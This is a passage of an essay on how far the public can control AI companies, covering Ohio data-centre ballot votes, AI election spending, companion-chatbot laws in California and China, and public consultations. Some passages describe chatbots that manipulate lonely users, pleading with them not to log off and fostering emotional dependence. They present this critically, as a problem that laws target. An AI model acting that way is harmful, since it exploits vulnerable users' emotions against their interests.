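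Some coverage made the results sound more drastic than they were. The news site Capital B reported that, outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted every planned facility. The list of Ohio results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) shows more variety:

| Kind of measure | Example in Ohio | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Hubbard | 76% |
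| Ban above a set power demand | Trenton (25 megawatts) | 80% |
| Citywide vote on each very large development | Grove City | 54.6% |
| Extra zoning review for "higher-impact development" | Sprigg | 53% |
| Noise rules, and a bond to back promises of jobs and tax revenue | Perry | 87% |

Only three of the Ohio measures banned all data centres. Eight applied only to data centres above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts. Elsewhere, some restrictions were temporary, lasting as little as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026)).

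For the biggest AI companies, however, a size limit may amount to a ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, could draw up to 1,400 megawatts. That is 56 times the limit Piqua's voters approved. The voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, after the commission approved Meta's project in an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings.

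### Projects with permission already

The votes may not stop the projects that prompted them. State law often protects "vested rights", which let a developer keep a permission it has already relied on, even if the rules change. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

A lawsuit over Trenton's new limit will test this. The property company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data centre there, ten times the limit. The city gave it a zoning certificate in December 2025, months before residents began collecting signatures, and the company says it has since invested $42.3 million. Residents demanded on 9 November that the city revoke the certificate, and Prologis sued the city three days later (WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026)).

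Resistance can be expensive for a small city. Urbana was already fighting a lawsuit from another developer, Thor Equities, when its voters approved a limit of 7.5 megawatts. Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting and loses, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). An early vote can stop a project before it is built. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, voted 86 to 14 percent for a ban that stopped at least one data centre that was nearly ready for construction (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)).

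The new limits may help some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain. National Law Review, writing for developers and investors, points out that data centres which already have permission and a power supply will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

### What the industry spent

Trenton's campaigners said they had won with $3,800 (WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026)). Across the country, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted by Capital B. The group was on the winning side and had reason to exaggerate the gap, but 40 defeats for the companies' side would be remarkable even if the gap were much smaller.

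Companies and their investors spent far more on candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two groups fought most directly over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law,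 in a Democratic primary. He lost after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, spent more than either group. Estimates range from $445 million to $474 million, the figure in El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026). Many of his candidates lost, but he was supporting Republicans in general, so their defeats don't show what voters thought of AI policy.

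The local votes show that people can beat a much richer opponent when they vote on a question directly. In the congressional races, voters chose between candidates, and much of the money on both sides of the AI debate came from people who build AI or invest in it.

### Why blocking a building doesn't change a chatbot

A model's behaviour depends on its training and instructions, wherever its computers are. If Trenton keeps a data centre out, the company can train the same model in another state, and Trenton's residents will get the same replies as everyone else. A data centre well under 25 megawatts could run a companion chatbot that sends lonely users pleas not to log off.

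WVXU found that voters worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy. They were not trying to change how chatbots behave either. A town could try to bargain over chatbots' behavior too, much as Perry made companies back their promises about jobs. But the applicant is often a property developer with no influence over its tenants' models, and hundreds of towns might make incompatible demands.

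Enough local vetoes could slow AI as a whole. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reports. If restrictions blocked all of that and half of it moved elsewhere, the country would lose about 22 percent of its planned capacity. This would be coarse control over the pace of development, which polls suggest many Americans want. But companies would decide how to use the computing power they had, and might cut back on safety tests rather than companion chatbots.

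### What the midterms changed

The elections on the same day gave the public's representatives more power over AI companies but had not changed any federal AI law by December. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January.

Passing laws will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republican votes. President Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

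A veto cannot stop a congressional investigation. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that committees can demand documents and summon witnesses. Congress can also attach conditions to agencies' funding, and the Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. A committee could, for example, order a company to hand over its research on emotional dependence. Publicity might embarrass the company into changing its chatbot, but the committee could not order that change.

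The president also keeps the powers he was already using against state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with laws he considered "onerous". The privacy group EPIC argues that he cannot abolish a state law this way. Even so, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the change, and accounts conflict on the government's part in them. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign in June that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law.

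The election's clearest effect on AI legislation so far has been on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. It would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After the election its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report, and the bill would still need the president's signature.

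### Laws that reach behaviour

Some governments already regulate what a chatbot says. A mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's death campaigned for California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

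This is detailed control, but only of a few situations. A chatbot can still tell an adult "I'll miss you" whenever she tries to leave. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to addressing emotional dependence.

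China has gone further. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that barred providers from designing human-like AI services to replace social contact or make users emotionally dependent. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. In *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026), the South China Morning Post reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing human-like custom agents. A government can therefore force companies to change how chatbots interact with people. But this is detailed control by the government rather than the public, because Chinese citizens could only comment on the draft and cannot vote out officials who ignore them.

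Other laws work through disclosure, audits or regulators. The table arranges the main ones from coarse to fine.

| Rule | What it decides | How detailed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's size limits | Whether a large data centre may be built | Very coarse | Passed; effect on existing projects disputed |
| California's law on the most powerful models (Senate Bill 53) | Whether large developers publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents | Coarse | In force since January 2026 |
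| Illinois' audit bill | Whether an independent auditor checks that developers follow their own policies | Coarse | Awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Conditions for high-risk uses; a ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Mostly coarse | Ban in force since February 2025; most high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Responses to suicidal users; reminders for minors | Fine, in a few situations | In force since January 2026 |
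| China's rules on human-like services | How a service handles dependence, long sessions and crises | Fine | In force since July 2026 |

The California and Illinois laws on powerful models let companies decide most of what their own policies say. An auditor in Illinois would have the same problem as Anthropic's evaluators, since a company with undemanding policies could easily pass the audit. The European ban on manipulation might cover a chatbot that exploits a lonely user, but somebody would have to prove that the chatbot distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause her significant harm.

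A federal law could combine audits with fines large enough to influence companies. A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte from June 2026 would have required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). During that time, voters in a state that wanted stricter rules on development would have had to persuade Congress.

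### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that executives and officials made these arrangements privately, without a public vote or any way to hold them accountable. Three of the companies are also setting up a joint body, modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator, to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. Austin notes that nobody would supervise this body, whereas a government agency supervises the securities regulator.

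The accord could still help, since a company that has publicly promised an audit may be embarrassed to refuse one. But the company may accept an awkward news story to avoid an expensive audit. Under California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, 10,000 users who each proved one violation could together claim at least $10 million.

### Consultations that changed little

Governments ask the public for comments more often than they let it vote. Aaronson and Moreno examined three consultations on AI from 2023 and 2024 in *Lost in Translation* (2025). They classified all respondents by their self-descriptions, then looked for evidence that governments had used the comments.

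| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | National plan for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Comments per million people (approximate) | 1 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
| Official response | Report mentioned the comments but did not show their influence | Final plan kept the draft's structure and content | Report linked public concerns to planned measures |

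The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and published its final plan six days later. Its science ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had included relevant contributions, but the plan did not identify any changes that came from the public.

Of the three governments, Australia's did best. It invited written comments, held roundtables and an online town hall, and explained in a published response how it would address the points people had raised. One result was a temporary group of expert advisers, which operated until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, although a temporary group is a modest result from 510 submissions.

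A missing explanation doesn't prove that comments had no effect, because officials may change a draft without saying why. But a government shouldn't simply do what its commenters ask. If Colombia had rewritten its plan to please 73 people, most of them academics, it would not have been following the public's wishes. Consultations would give the public more influence if governments recruited representative participants and explained why they accepted or rejected each proposal. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey in which only 32 percent of people across OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, thought their government was likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

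### Fraud in Taiwan and welfare in Amsterdam

In two cases, officials consulted people about a specific problem and the outcome matched what those people wanted. It is less clear how much of the outcome was due to their input.

Taiwan had a problem with fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who, as a group, resembled the population. They met online for a day in small groups. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85 percent supported the resulting package of measures. In July, parliament passed a law that requires platforms to verify their advertisers' identities and makes platforms that break the rules share liability for victims' losses.

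Parliament might have passed much the same law without the assembly. Fraud was already a priority for the government, which had tightened the rules on online investment adverts in 2023, and parties that disagreed about much else wanted to act. The sequence is still encouraging, and the measures were costly for powerful companies, but the ministry's drafts from before March 2024 would be better evidence of the assembly's influence, especially if they left out shared liability. The law governs platforms' adverts, not the behaviour of an AI model, though it does show that a public can agree on fairly specific duties for technology companies.

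Amsterdam planned to use an AI model to predict which welfare applications needed investigation for fraud or error, and it tried hard to make the model fair. The city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed it, partly because members objected to treating applicants as suspects, but the city went ahead with a pilot. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025.

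Tests before the pilot had shown that the model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers adjusted its training data. In live use on about 1,600 applications, the model was biased in a different way, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and Amsterdam ended the project.

The council got the result it wanted, but apparently because the model performed badly. A fair and accurate model would probably have stayed in use, even though some members' objections would have applied to it equally. The council may have made officials more cautious or more willing to stop, but it could not force them to do either.

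Citizens' assemblies give participants more time to learn about a subject, but they usually have no more authority than Amsterdam's council. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. No institution had to adopt their recommendations. An assembly would need a law or contract to give it binding power.

### A decision that costs the company something

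The best evidence that the public controls a developer, rather than happening to agree with it, would be a binding public decision about AI behaviour that the developer carried out against its own interest. A developer could promise to adopt a representative forum's answers to 20 questions about its companion chatbot, such as whether the chatbot may plead with users who want to log off. Before the forum met, the company would give an independent body a sealed list of its preferred answers and what it expected each alternative to cost. Suppose the forum disagreed with the company on six questions. If the company carried out all six decisions, including one that cut the time people spent on the app by 8 percent, the public would have had real power over it. If it carried out only the four that cost it nothing, that would support the pessimists who expect owners to let the public decide only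 when the decision costs them little. The promise should be a contract with a large penalty for breaking it, since a company may abandon a voluntary promise when profits fall.

Governments could make a similar test possible by publishing a complete draft before each consultation and recording every later change and the reason for it. Independent readers could then count how often a representative group disagreed with the draft and how often officials changed it to match the group's view.

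Researchers could also measure how laws change chatbots' behaviour. When another state passes a companion-chatbot law, they could hold the same test conversations from accounts there and in a neighbouring state without one, before and after the law takes effect. If the share of replies that met the new standard rose from 60 to 95 percent in the first state and from 60 to 65 percent in the second, the law would probably account for about 30 percentage points of the first state's increase. If a company changed its chatbot everywhere, as Replika did after Italy intervened, the researchers would have to compare it with the chatbots of companies the law did not cover.
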